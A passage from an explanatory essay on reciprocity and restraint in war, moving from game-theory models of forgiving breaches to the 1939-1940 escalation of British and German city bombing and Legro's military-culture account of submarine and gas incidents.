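- **The victim may miss some breaches.** A player that notices only 80% of breaches can safely forgive one in six of those it sees. If it notices only two-thirds, it cannot afford to forgive any.

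With the original payoffs, a government that forgave half of all breaches would be too generous, because an enemy that alternated between breach and restraint would average 3.25 points, more than it could get by keeping the limit.

Counting apparent accidents gives some protection against deliberate breaches disguised as accidents. If each round carries a 1% risk of an accident, five or more accidents in 100 rounds would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so five would be good grounds for suspicion. Three or more would happen about 8% of the time, so an enemy could probably add one or two deliberate breaches without being detected. The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent. A faulty navigation method or a week of bad weather can cause several together, as when American bombers repeatedly hit Swiss towns in 1944.

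### Players that learn

The strategies discussed so far stay the same throughout the game. In an October 2026 study, Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players that kept adjusting their strategies. Each player had one probability of cooperating after the other side cooperated, which Wolfe and Plotkin call reciprocity, and another of cooperating after it defected, which they call forgiveness. Every player repeatedly played all the others, then changed both probabilities in whatever direction would raise its own score fastest. A player that cooperated lost half a point and gave the other player one point.

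Forgiveness collapsed in every simulated population. In this game, a player gains by cooperating more only if the other player's chance of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher after cooperation than after defection. The players started with random strategies, which on average were as likely to cooperate after defection as after cooperation, so each player did better by cooperating less.

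If all players learned at the same rate, the population then ended in constant defection. But if their rates varied widely, it recovered and settled close to generous tit-for-tat, with players forgiving about half of all defections. The same reasoning that gives a forgiveness rate of one-third for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives one-half here, since a player gains half a point by defecting and loses one point if retaliation is certain.

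Slow learners made it possible for cooperation to recover. Fast learners soon gave up both reciprocity and forgiveness, but slow learners still had high reciprocity when most of the others had begun to defect. Forgiving constant defectors greatly lowers a player's payoff, while being willing to return cooperation barely affects it because there is little cooperation to return. The slow learners therefore stopped forgiving but kept their reciprocity, which made them close to tit-for-tat players. As they gained influence, cooperation became worthwhile for everyone else, and forgiveness rose again. The difference in learning rates mattered mainly before this turning point, since cooperation still recovered if Wolfe and Plotkin gave all the players the same, sufficiently low rate at that point.

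They also disturbed populations that had already reached generous tit-for-tat, in 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with equal rates. The populations returned to full reciprocity in every simulation with varied rates and in none with equal rates.

Small random changes in the players' strategies also led a population with equal learning rates back to something close to generous tit-for-tat. But when just two players learned from each other with the same kind of random changes, they still ended in mutual defection. Two enemies at war are more like that pair than like a population of 2,500.

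## How Britain and Germany came to bomb each other's cities, 1939 to 1940

Britain and Germany each began the Second World War promising not to bomb the other's civilians as long as the other side also held back. No treaty on air warfare bound them. A conference at The Hague had drafted rules in 1923 that would have banned the bombing of civilians away from the fighting, but states objected and never ratified them (Maier 2005, *Targeting the city*).

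The promises answered an appeal from US President Roosevelt. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, he asked every government that might enter the war to declare that it would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Despite this absolute wording, the promise depended on "the understanding that" all opponents would scrupulously observe the same rules.

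Britain accepted Roosevelt's appeal the same day. Hitler told the Reichstag on 1 September that he had ordered his air force to attack only military objectives, and threatened a devastating answer to any enemy who took advantage of this. On 2 September Britain and France jointly declared that they would bomb only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word", and reserved the right to act as they saw fit if the enemy did not show the same restraint. Germany formally replied to Roosevelt through the Swedish minister on 18 September, according to the British official history, Webster and Frankland's *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (1961).

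In these declarations, each side said what it would refrain from doing and what event would release it from that restraint. They did not define a military objective, as Sallagar, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, points out. A barracks clearly is one, but a railway yard or a power station in the middle of a town might not be. The declarations also gave no way to judge whether a breach was deliberate.

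Britain also had practical reasons to hold back. Its bomber force had just over 200 aircraft available on an average day, far fewer than Germany's, and needed many of its crews to train new ones. Webster and Frankland call this restraint a matter of expediency as much as morality.

### Warsaw, September 1939

Reports soon arrived from Poland that German aircraft were bombing open towns and machine-gunning refugees. On 14 September the American ambassador, Anthony Biddle, cabled that he found it hard to explain much of the bombing except as an attempt to terrorise civilians. Warsaw refused to surrender, and German artillery and aircraft destroyed a substantial part of the city before it gave up on 27 September. Estimates of civilian deaths in the siege, from shells as well as bombs, run as high as 25,000.

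Germany denied that bombing Warsaw broke its promise. It described the city as a defended fortress and the bombers as "vertical artillery". In November 1942 Hitler was still arguing that he had asked the city to surrender five times before he attacked.

Sallagar thinks there may have been some truth in this. He cites Asher Lee, a wartime British intelligence officer, who concluded that the German air force had not deliberately attacked non-military targets in Poland. But the Polish government had already fled, the defenders were running out of supplies, and Hitler wanted the city by 30 September so he could move his forces west. Germany also weakened its own case by making a film of the campaign, *Baptism of Fire*, and showing it to neutral audiences to impress them with the ruthlessness of its forces.

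Some senior British officers concluded that Germany had broken its word and that Britain was free to bomb more widely. Air Commodore John Slessor, who directed plans at the Air Staff, had suggested on 7 September that Britain might benefit from striking while Germany was busy in the east. He considered power stations and oil plants in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, legitimate targets.

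The Cabinet decided in October that Britain should not be the first to "take the gloves off" while it was weaker in the air. It would consider attacking the Ruhr only if Germany invaded Belgium or killed large numbers of civilians by bombing an Allied country. Poland was an ally, so ministers either did not accept that Germany had deliberately bombed civilians there or chose to keep their restraint even though the bombing had released them from it. The condition about Belgium also went beyond the public declaration, since Germany could invade Belgium without bombing civilians. Germany had no way of knowing that such an invasion might lead Britain to bomb the Ruhr.

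### Scapa Flow and Sylt, March 1940

For the next few months British bombers attacked German warships and dropped leaflets over German towns. On the night of 16 March 1940 German aircraft attacked the area around Scapa Flow, the British fleet's anchorage in Orkney. The raid did little military damage, but bombs that fell on land killed a civilian.

In a limited reply, Britain sent fifty bombers on the night of 19 March to attack the German seaplane base at Hörnum, on the island of Sylt. Webster and Frankland write that the planners chose Hörnum because it was far enough from houses to avoid endangering civilians. Forty-one crews reported that they had found and bombed the base, but photographs taken afterwards showed no apparent damage.

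Each side could describe its target as naval, and neither treated the exchange as ending the promises. In April German aircraft bombed undefended Norwegian towns, including Kristiansand and Elverum, but Britain still did not bomb German industry.

### From Mönchengladbach to the Ruhr, May 1940

Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France on 10 May. Britain and France announced that they reserved the right to take "appropriate" action if Germany bombed civilians in their own countries or any country they were helping. On the same day German aircraft bombed Freiburg by mistake, and Germany blamed its enemies.

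On the night of 11 May, about 37 British bombers attacked roads and railways in and around Mönchengladbach, a German town west of the Rhine. Supplies could reach the invading army through the town. The raid killed four civilians, including an Englishwoman who lived there. Britain regarded the raid as part of the land battle and therefore as an attack on military targets, but people in the town had no reason to see it that way.

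Historians disagree about whether this raid began the British bombing of Germany. Sallagar leaves it out and calls a raid four nights later the first on the German mainland. Webster and Frankland also date the start of the strategic offensive to the later raid, but they use "strategic" only for attacks on the enemy's war economy.

German aircraft bombed Rotterdam on 14 May, while German troops were besieging the city. Their commanders had asked for dive-bombers to weaken the Dutch positions before an assault. General Schmidt, the corps commander, then decided that the Dutch were about to surrender and tried to call off the attack, but a force of larger Heinkel bombers came anyway. Schmidt had red flares fired to turn them back, but at least half of the crews missed or ignored them. He later apologised to the Dutch commander.

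After the war Hermann Göring and Albert Kesselring, the air commanders responsible, testified that they had not known about the surrender talks at Rotterdam. Sallagar thinks they were probably lying. He puts the number of dead at 980, while reports at the time gave 30,000 casualties. Few people outside Germany believed the German explanation that this had been a tactical attack on a defended city, partly because Hitler had threatened to destroy Rotterdam if it did not surrender.

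On 15 May the War Cabinet authorised attacks east of the Rhine. That night 99 bombers set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr. Britain had previously limited itself to purely military objectives, but now it also allowed targets "as closely related as possible" to military establishments, which could include much of German industry. The decision did not permit attacks on civilians as such. In an order on 4 June, the Air Staff reminded Bomber Command that night bombing must not become indiscriminate, but allowed crews who could not find an oil plant or an aircraft factory to bomb any lit or otherwise identifiable target.

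The order of events fits more than one explanation of the Cabinet's decision. The decision came the day after Germany bombed Rotterdam, and official British histories treat that raid as the trigger. But the British and French governments had agreed in April to bomb railway yards and oil plants in the Ruhr if Germany invaded the Low Countries. Winston Churchill's new government had also been debating the question for four days, while German troops broke through the French lines at Sedan.

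### Germany's response, May to August 1940

Germany did not answer the Ruhr raids with similar attacks on British industry. Göring wanted to send his air force against Britain in revenge, but according to Sallagar, Hitler dismissed the idea. Hitler said that the disaster in France must have unnerved the British, and that somebody had probably lost his head or the RAF had acted without the Cabinet's permission.

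Hitler believed, or pretended to believe, that a British Cabinet decision was an unauthorised act. Discounting a real escalation in this way, the opposite of a false alarm, helped to keep German restraint in place for a while.

In a directive of 24 May, Hitler promised the German air force full freedom of action against Britain as soon as it had enough aircraft to spare, beginning with a crushing reprisal for British attacks on the Ruhr. That reprisal did not follow, but German aircraft made smaller raids on British ports, airfields and factories in June and July, and some of these raids killed civilians. On 19 July Hitler told the Reichstag that Churchill was waging an air war on German civilians, that he himself had hardly responded so far, and that this might change.

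German planners were meanwhile preparing the justification for attacks on cities. On 30 June General Alfred Jodl, head of operations at the armed forces high command, wrote a memorandum on how to defeat Britain that included periodic terror attacks "proclaimed as reprisals". Britain had by then been raiding the Ruhr for six weeks, and Germany had already named those raids as an occasion for reprisals. Sallagar overlooks this when he remarks that Jodl planned the attacks before Britain had provided any such occasion. Still, Jodl's wording shows that he wanted the attacks in order to break British resistance and intended to present them publicly as reprisals.

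In his directive of 1 August, Hitler ordered the German air force to defeat the Royal Air Force (RAF) and reserved for himself the decision to use terror attacks as reprisals. The law of reprisal also requires a decision at the highest level, but the directive set no test for when he would authorize such attacks and no limit on what would follow.

### London and Berlin, 24 August to 7 September

The main German air offensive against Britain began on 13 August. It targeted airfields, aircraft factories and ports, some of them close to houses. On 15 August a raid on the airport at Croydon, on the southern edge of London, killed about sixty people. But no bombs had fallen on central London since 1918, and Hitler had forbidden attacks on London without his express permission.

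| Date in 1940 | Event |
|---|---|
| Night of 24 August | About twelve German bombers stray off course and bomb London |
| Night of 25 August | British bombers attack Berlin for the first time |
| 28, 30 and 31 August | Britain raids Berlin three more times |
| 30 August | Jodl tells his staff that Hitler has permitted a mass attack on London |
| 3 September | Göring meets his air fleet commanders to plan it |
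| 4 September | Hitler threatens in a speech to destroy British cities |
| Nights of 5 and 6 September | German aircraft bomb the London docks |
| 7 September | Germany begins the mass attack on London |

On 24 August, German crews had orders to attack aircraft factories at Rochester and Kingston and oil tanks at Thameshaven, all within about thirty miles of central London. They bombed the City of London, Bethnal Green and several suburbs instead. The bombs started fires and destroyed many homes but killed few people.

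The evidence that this was a mistake is good but mostly indirect. The crews had other targets, and bombing London would have broken Hitler's orders. The German author Cajus Bekker reports that Göring sent an angry message demanding the names of those responsible and threatening to transfer their commanders to the infantry. Sallagar could not judge how reliable this report was, because Bekker's book gives no references. None of the other German accounts he consulted mentions the raid.

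British ministers knew nothing of the German orders. German aircraft had also attacked Birmingham, Bristol, Liverpool and South Wales that night, and the government was expecting an invasion, so it took the bombing of London as deliberate. Churchill recalled that the War Cabinet wanted "to hit back, to raise the stakes, and to defy the enemy". British bombers left for Berlin the next night, so there was hardly time for an inquiry like the one that had traced the Freiburg bombs in six days.

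Bomber Command would have preferred a closer target. Sources say it sent between about 50 and 95 aircraft to Berlin. The figures differ partly because other bombers were out that night and many crews who set out for Berlin could not find their targets. Officially, they were to attack industrial sites. Cloud covered the city, the bombs did little damage and nobody in Berlin died. The raid of 28 August was more effective and killed about ten people.

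The raids embarrassed the German government, which had told people in Berlin that they were safe. When Hitler returned to the capital on 29 August, Göring was already asking his commanders for plans. By the next day Hitler had agreed to the attack on London. No record survives of how he reached the decision, and there is no proof he knew that German aircraft had bombed London first. Sallagar thinks he must have known, because the foreign press had reported it.

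Hitler gave his public justification on 4 September at a mass meeting in Berlin. He said he had put up with British night raids for three months in the hope that they would stop, and that Churchill had mistaken this for weakness. By this account, Britain had broken the limit in May, and London played no part. He promised to answer a few thousand kilograms of British bombs with hundreds of thousands, and shouted, "If they attack our cities, we will simply rub out theirs."

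This had some features of a reprisal, including a clear warning and a hint that the attacks could end if Britain stopped. But Hitler had already authorised the assault, Göring's commanders were preparing it, and a response a hundred times the size of the offence was disproportionate.

On the afternoon of 7 September about 300 bombers and 600 fighters attacked London. Another 250 bombers came after dark, guided by the fires. Sallagar says the two attacks killed about a thousand people, while other accounts give about 430. The British government was surprised because it had stopped taking Hitler's threats seriously and expected more attacks on fighter airfields before an invasion.

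Germany still claimed to observe a limit. Hitler had told Göring to concentrate on the docks and public utilities, and an order of 14 September reserved terror attacks on purely residential areas as the "ultimate" means of pressure. But the air force's log for 8 September listed Kensington and Buckingham Palace among the places where it had concentrated its bombs. Göring boasted on the radio that he had struck the enemy's heart. German bombers returned night after night for almost two months. From 7 September to the end of the year, air raids killed 13,596 people in Greater London and put another 18,378 in hospital.

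### How night bombing blurred the line

For much of 1940, both sides claimed to be aiming at military and industrial targets. Their orders often did specify such targets, but this had very little effect on where the bombs fell, because crews flying at night seldom hit what they were aiming at.

Britain had turned to night bombing because its bombers could not survive by day. Twice in December 1939, German fighters destroyed half of a small British bomber force in daylight over the North Sea. The bombers were safer at night but had more trouble finding their targets. In October 1940 Sir Richard Peirse, the new head of Bomber Command, estimated that only one in five of his aircraft found the target on long flights, and one in three on shorter ones. Many of his colleagues were more optimistic, and British planners still assumed that bombs fell an average of 300 yards from the aiming point.

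Webster and Frankland explain that the British relied largely on what their bomber crews reported. On the night of 7 November, British bombers attacked the Krupp arms works in Essen. The Wellington crews described explosions and fires that merged into one long blaze. Other crews, some of whom arrived while the Wellingtons were still attacking, saw little or nothing. The only photograph the staff mentioned showed some woods.

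German crews also struggled to hit precise targets in defended cities at night. The British historian Basil Collier compared their chances to those of a blind man playing darts. Londoners were therefore in almost the same danger whether or not Hitler's order covered residential districts.

The inaccuracy also changed what the attackers wanted to hit. In July 1940 Sir Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, complained that the aircraft factories on his target list stood in thinly populated areas, so the many bombs that missed them would "hit nothing else of importance". In a town, the misses would at least do some damage. On 9 September, two days after the mass attack on London, Bomber Command told its captains to look for other targets in industrial areas so that they would bring fewer bombs home.

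Portal went further on 11 September. He proposed that Britain name twenty German towns in a radio broadcast and bomb one of them indiscriminately after each indiscriminate German attack on a British town. Each raid would use about 150 aircraft. This was close to tit-for-tat, with a public warning and a response of fixed size. He suggested that if the government disliked the publicity, it could instead bomb a town such as Essen, all of which he thought Britain could treat as a military objective.

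The Air Staff resisted at first. Peirse, then its vice-chief, had just told Churchill that British bombing was effective because it aimed at particular targets. The directive of 21 September kept oil as the basis of the longer-term plan but also ordered raids on Berlin to disturb the population, even though the Air Staff saw no targets there that mattered to its main plans.

In October Portal became head of the air force. A directive of 30 October made German morale a main target alongside oil. When the weather was too poor to attack oil plants, bombers were to start fires in a town and then bomb the fires to keep firemen from putting them out. Webster and Frankland write that the directive officially ended the fiction that the crews were attacking military objectives in the towns.

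The distinction had been fragile for years. In 1928 Sir Hugh Trenchard, then head of the RAF, thought it legitimate to terrorise munitions workers into staying away from work, but not to bomb a city just to terrorise its people. Maier considers this distinction too fine to guide strategy. Munitions workers lived among everyone else, and a crew that could barely find the town could not target them separately.

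### Munich, Coventry and Mannheim

On the night of 8 November British bombers attacked Munich, where Hitler had just given his annual speech to mark his failed coup of 1923. Britain could cite the city's railway yards as a target, but the date gave the raid an obvious political meaning. The attack did little damage and caused few casualties.

About 450 German bombers attacked Coventry on the night of 14 November. They killed 568 people, destroyed much of the city centre and burned out the medieval cathedral. Germany announced the raid as a reprisal for the bombing of Munich and also described Coventry as a centre of the arms industry. Coventry did make aircraft engines and military vehicles, often in factories surrounded by workers' homes. But the two justifications did not fit together well, because Germany could lawfully attack arms factories without claiming a reprisal, and the raid on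 Munich's railway yards did not make it lawful to bomb Coventry's city centre.

Heavy raids on Southampton followed later in the month. The War Cabinet then approved a plan to destroy the centre of a German town, and on the night of 16 December Britain sent 134 aircraft to Mannheim in retaliation for Coventry and Southampton. The most experienced crews went first with incendiary bombs, and the rest had orders to aim at the fires. Webster and Frankland identify this as the first British attack deliberately aimed at the centre of a town.

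Of the 134 crews, 102 reported bombing Mannheim, and most described a town centre in flames. Peirse sent his congratulations. Five days later a reconnaissance aircraft photographed the town, and he saw that the raid had failed in its main purpose. Some of the first fires were outside the target area, so the crews that aimed at them had scattered their bombs widely. Peirse told his commanders that in future he counted on most bombs falling within half a mile of the aiming point, a circle more than eight times as large as the one the planners had assumed.

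The raid killed 34 people, far fewer than the attack on Coventry, although its purpose was to destroy the town centre.

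## Why some breaches were answered and others ignored

By the end of 1940 Britain and Germany were both aiming at the centres of towns. A popular account traces this to 24 August, when German crews bombed London by mistake. According to the RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four*, the RAF attacked Berlin in retaliation for the mistaken bombing, and Hitler ordered an all-out attack on London in revenge. A magazine article, The Past's *The Battle of Britain*, adds that Germany was close to defeating the RAF at the time, and that an enraged Hitler diverted his bombers from successful attacks on British airfields.

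According to one account, Britain bombed Berlin because bombs had fallen on London, and Hitler then attacked London in retaliation. Historians have disputed both explanations.

### Why Britain bombed Berlin

British ministers, who were expecting an invasion, took the bombing of London as deliberate. Richard Overy's *Battle of Britain* (2024) treats the raid on Berlin as a response to much more than one night's bombing. German air raids killed 258 civilians in Britain in July and 1,075 in August. Bombs fell on Croydon and Wimbledon, in south London, on the night of 18 August. Overy says they fell on central London on the night of 22 August, two nights before the raid that Sallagar calls the first since 1918. If this is right, Britain would have had grounds for complaint even with immediate proof that the crews of 24 August had lost their way. The accident may still explain the date of the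 reply, since British bombers left for Berlin the next night.

*Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* (1963), by the American political scientist George Quester, drew attention to how long the restraints on bombing had lasted in a war that people remember as total. In tacit bargaining of this kind, each side shows what it will tolerate by what it bombs and what it spares, without negotiating. In a later book, Quester suggested that Churchill ordered the raid on Berlin to provoke an attack on London. German raids on airfields threatened Fighter Command, the RAF's fighter force, and bombers sent to London could not attack airfields at the same time. Churchill would then have knowingly given up the limit that protected London to save the fighters Britain needed to survive.

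Legro objects that this explanation seems plausible mainly because it matches what happened afterwards, and that little direct evidence supports it. The timing is also wrong. Sallagar notes that the German air force began to concentrate on fighter bases only on 24 August, when Britain lost 22 fighters and Germany 38 aircraft. Churchill could hardly have known on 25 August that a dangerous new phase had begun. Fighter Command did lose pilots faster than it could train them that month, but Overy's figures show that its operational fighters increased from 672 on 23 August to 738 on 6 September.

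On 20 July Churchill had already asked the Air Staff about bombing Berlin in reply to an attack on London, and had given 1 September as a planning date. Legro takes the date as a sign that Churchill's intentions did not necessarily depend on what Germany did. But Churchill had also mentioned the advantage of waiting for longer nights and the new Stirling bomber, so he may have chosen 1 September because he thought a reply would be feasible by then.

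A more serious charge is that Churchill knew the bombing of London was a mistake and used it as an excuse. Legro traces the charge to David Irving, a British writer whom an English court later found to have deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. Irving wrote that British intelligence had learned from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden his air force to bomb London. His source was an interview with R. V. Jones, a scientific adviser to the Air Ministry, and nobody has corroborated the claim.

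The claim could be true. Murray writes in *German and British Adaptations and the Context of German Strategic Decision Making* that British codebreakers had been reading the German air force's Enigma messages on a large scale since April. Legro adds that a dozen aircraft, light damage and four deaths did not look like the start of a major campaign. But a government that knew of the ban could still have thought that Hitler had just lifted it. Legro does not cite the evidence needed to support the claim, which would be either an intercept that reached Churchill before the bombers left for Berlin or a record of someone telling him that the German crews had lost their way.

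### Why Hitler attacked London

A breach causes the enemy's response if, without it, the response would not have happened, or would have come later or been milder. It is a pretext if the enemy would have done the same thing anyway and uses the breach as a justification. The response follows the breach in both cases, so the fact that Germany attacked London after Britain attacked Berlin does not show whether the Berlin raids were a cause or a pretext.

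Overy makes the fullest case that the Berlin raids were a pretext for bombing London. By late August, poor intelligence had led German commanders to believe that Fighter Command was finished. The next stage in their July plans was to attack industry, transport and military targets in and around the cities, and they had already sent bombers to Bristol, Liverpool and Birmingham at night. On 2 September Göring ordered the destruction of selected targets in London, and on 5 September Hitler directed a general campaign against cities and morale. Overy doubts that the Berlin raids affected even the timing, and thinks they gave German leaders what Goebbels called an "alibi".

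Overy writes on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, that the alibi was for people in western Germany, who were demanding reprisals for the British raids after weeks of nights in shelters. The government had already ordered raids on London to prepare for the invasion, so it could satisfy that demand by calling the first big raid a vengeance attack.

The two September orders do not prove that Germany would have attacked London without the Berlin raids, because both came after the first raid and after 30 August, when Jodl reported that Hitler had given permission. Earlier documents are better evidence. Murray recounts that on 24 July a German air corps listed ruthless "retaliatory" attacks on major British cities among its four main tasks. In a draft directive of 13 August, the armed forces high command proposed a ruthless air attack on London just before the landing, so that fleeing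 crowds would block the roads. But military staffs draft many plans that their governments never carry out, and Hitler's ban on bombing London was still in force in mid-August.

Sallagar also thinks Hitler used the Berlin raids as an excuse, but gives a different reason for the attack on London. Hitler had ordered huge preparations for an invasion, mainly to frighten Britain into making peace. By late August the threat had not worked, and his army and navy doubted they could land. People abroad had begun to mock him, and a shop in occupied Brussels advertised bathing suits for swimming the Channel. The spectacular destruction of London would let him drop the invasion without humiliation and might even make Britain surrender. This explanation fits Hitler's conduct well, but Sallagar had to infer the reasoning from circumstances.

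In *The Battle of Britain*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI, the historian Christina Goulter argues almost the reverse of Overy's point about intelligence. She writes that German analysts knew from intercepted signals that Fighter Command was not beaten, and that Hitler turned to the cities because the attack on the fighters had failed. The German commanders may have disagreed. Sallagar repeats a story that at a meeting on 3 September Field Marshal Sperrle put British strength at a thousand fighters, while Field Marshal Kesselring insisted that Britain had almost none left. Göring said that an attack on London would force the RAF to commit its last reserves. The story seems to come from Sperrle himself, since no written record of the meeting exists.

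The main reason to doubt the popular account is that none of these motives depends on the Berlin raids. A record of what Hitler and Göring discussed between 25 and 30 August could settle the matter, as could an order to attack London that Hitler approved before 25 August, but historians have found neither. The American historian Telford Taylor, whom Sallagar quotes, took a middle position. He thought the Berlin raids provoked Hitler into lifting his ban, and that the attack might have come later without them, but that reprisal was only one of several motives. The evidence fits this view about as well as it fits Overy's, but gives little support to the idea that London would have been safe if Britain had not bombed Berlin.

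### The British idea of a fair reply

Sallagar thinks Britain made its own mistake about reprisals. British leaders believed that a punishment should match the offence, and after the bombing of London they thought a raid on Berlin settled the matter. When Germany dropped parachute mines on London, Churchill wanted to drop one on a German city for each one that fell. The British assumed that Hitler thought the same way about reprisals and would also consider the matter settled.

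Hitler did not accept that an enemy had a right to retaliate, so he treated any response to a German attack as a new offence that called for a much larger punishment. Sallagar gives a later example from 1942, when Britain bombed old German trading towns. Germany had already bombed London for months, but it treated the British raids as an unprovoked crime and attacked English cathedral cities in return. The two sides were like the contrite players who disagree about who breached first, except that Hitler also made the punishment much larger than the offence.

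German raids on London in late August weaken one of Sallagar's arguments. He writes that Germany did not follow up the first bombing of London for two weeks while Britain kept attacking Berlin, which would make Britain look like the side that kept the exchange going. But Overy lists eleven London districts and nearby towns that German aircraft bombed on the night of 28 August alone, including St Pancras, close to the centre, so people in London saw no pause in the exchange.

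Sallagar concedes that the British mistake probably made no difference in 1940, because Hitler would have attacked London anyway. He thinks the same mistake could be dangerous in a future war, because a reply that one side considers modest and final might give an enemy an excuse to abandon all restraint.

Hitler may have believed he was still observing a limit even after the mass attack on London. On 14 September the air force's chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, asked for permission to bomb residential areas without restriction. Hitler was not yet willing to try to cause mass panic, and mentioned possible British retaliation against German cities. Sallagar finds the exchange unreal, because German bombs had been falling all over London for a week. If Hitler meant what he said, fear of retaliation was still restraining him, but the British could not have noticed.

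### Legro's explanation: military culture

Germany reacted little to the first British raids in May, while Britain answered the bombing of London within a day. Legro proposes that this difference came from military culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the best way to fight. The motives of Hitler and Churchill do not fully explain the difference.

In his account, a military service puts money, training and intelligence work into the kind of warfare it believes in. When the enemy seems to break a limit on that kind of warfare, the service's officers tend to see the breach as deliberate, publicise it and recommend a response they have already prepared. When the breach concerns a kind of warfare they dislike, they look for an innocent explanation, keep the news quiet and discourage retaliation. Political leaders then choose among the options their officers have given them.

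The RAF believed in bombing an enemy's homeland. Trenchard, its early head, had held that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its physical damage by twenty to one, and he kept officers who agreed with him. Churchill had been sceptical before the war and opposed unrestricted bombing as late as 7 May 1940. By 8 July he saw no way to defeat Hitler without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". Legro attributes the change largely to the advice Churchill received and to bombers being the weapon Britain had most ready.

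The German air force gave priority to defeating enemy aircraft and supporting the army. Even its larger bombers had to be able to dive-bomb, which made them worse at long-range bombing of cities. When Britain bombed Mönchengladbach and the Ruhr, German air commanders were busy with the battle in France and did not press for a matching campaign.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Legro acknowledges that Murray sees a stronger German interest in strategic bombing than he does, and that Hitler held back partly because he wanted peace with Britain. The same German air force also attacked London in September, although its culture cannot have changed much in four months. Legro can answer that his theory concerns how states respond to accidents, and that the September attack was a deliberate escalation, but then his theory does not explain the event that ended German restraint. In the meantime,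 German aircraft had also flown inland over Britain on all but four nights in July, according to *The Rationale behind the Blitz*, by the military history society BMMHS.

### Submarines

Legro's discussion of submarines is mostly about why accidents happen. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine had to make sure passengers and crew were safe before it sank a merchant ship. Germany and Britain had both accepted the rule, and on 3 September 1939 the commander of the German submarines, Karl Dönitz, repeated the order to obey it. That evening Fritz-Julius Lemp, captain of the submarine U-30, torpedoed the liner *Athenia*.

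Lemp said he had taken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, it was neither zigzagging nor unlit, the evening was clear, and Lemp had come close enough to see that it had lifeboats and no guns. Legro blames Lemp's training. German submariners had learned to attack merchant shipping aggressively and not to miss a chance, and they were told of the restrictions only on the eve of war. The navy's denial was sincere, but Dönitz, who had trained the crews, thought it quite possible that one of those crews was responsible.

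British naval officers valued battleships and looked down on submarine attacks against trade. They used submarines mainly to scout and to attack warships. A week after the *Athenia* sank, the British submarine *Triton* mistakenly sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*. On 12 December the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away. The *Salmon*'s captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove him off. The *Bremen* was in fact carrying troops, so he could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

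Each of these captains acted as his navy had trained him to, but their circumstances also differed. Lemp met the *Athenia* within hours of Britain's declaration of war. The captain of the *Salmon* had had three months to get used to the war, and by then everyone knew from the *Athenia* how serious such a mistake could be.

The British response to the *Athenia* fits the theory less well. Under the theory, a navy that disliked submarine attacks on trade should have been ready to accept the sinking as an accident. Britain instead called the accident intentional and took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the Protocol. German submariners used these measures to argue for an end to the restrictions, which Germany had largely abandoned in its attacks on British shipping by October. But Britain did not begin unrestricted submarine attacks on German ships until the spring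 of 1940.

### Gas

Legro's best evidence that armed forces excuse breaches comes from gas warfare. During the German invasion of Poland in September 1939, Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło, killing or injuring several German soldiers. The German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, but Legro thinks the Germans reached this conclusion more from hope than from careful analysis. General Hermann Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, later called the finding "a great relief to us". Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident for propaganda.

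In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks: two by artillery, two by armoured vehicles and one by a bomber. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. German analysts conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, but decided that they did not have enough "objective" evidence of the attacks and took no further action. Their demand for this much proof suggests that they did not want to retaliate.

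British officials were just as reluctant. In late 1940 they heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and the British commander in the Middle East suggested threatening to reply in kind. The War Office refused, and told him not to publicise any Italian use of gas. In 1942 the War Office received reports that left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The Geneva Protocol did not bind Britain towards Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, and China was an ally. The army still advised ignoring the reports.

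Churchill nearly made British restraint depend on Soviet reports. In 1942 he promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, partly because they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, so a false alarm in Moscow could have started a gas war in western Europe.

The worst gas incident involved the Allies' own stocks. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari, in southern Italy, and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas contaminated the water, where many sailors were swimming to safety, and drifted over the town. Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many from the poisoned water and air. The Allies had only stored the gas, and the German crews did not know what the ship carried. But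 the Allies could have accused Germany of starting a gas war, and Germany could have taken the cargo as proof that the Allies were about to start one.

The Allies instead censored mail from military bases and told doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. When they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did first. At Anzio, on Italy's west coast, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

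The armed forces on both sides disliked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who had come with it in the First World War, and the RAF did not want gas to take up space in its bombers. German generals relied on fast advances, and gas would have slowed their troops and crowded their supply lines. Legro argues that this dislike led both sides to accept explanations for gas incidents that the RAF would never have accepted for bombs on London.

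### How well the theory does

Legro compares his theory with three others. The first, from the Prussian military writer Carl von Clausewitz, is that "friction" makes accidents unpredictable, and most likely when fighting is complex and information is poor. The second is the security dilemma, in which each side fears that the other will strike first, so escalation is likely where surprise brings a large advantage. The third, traditional organisation theory, predicts that all armed forces will push to use any weapon they have practised with. The table shows whether, in Legro's view, each theory predicts an accident or unintended escalation in each case.

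| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Military culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: sinking of the *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain: encounter with the *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Germany: sinking of the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain: bombs on London | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany: bombs on Mönchengladbach and the Ruhr | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
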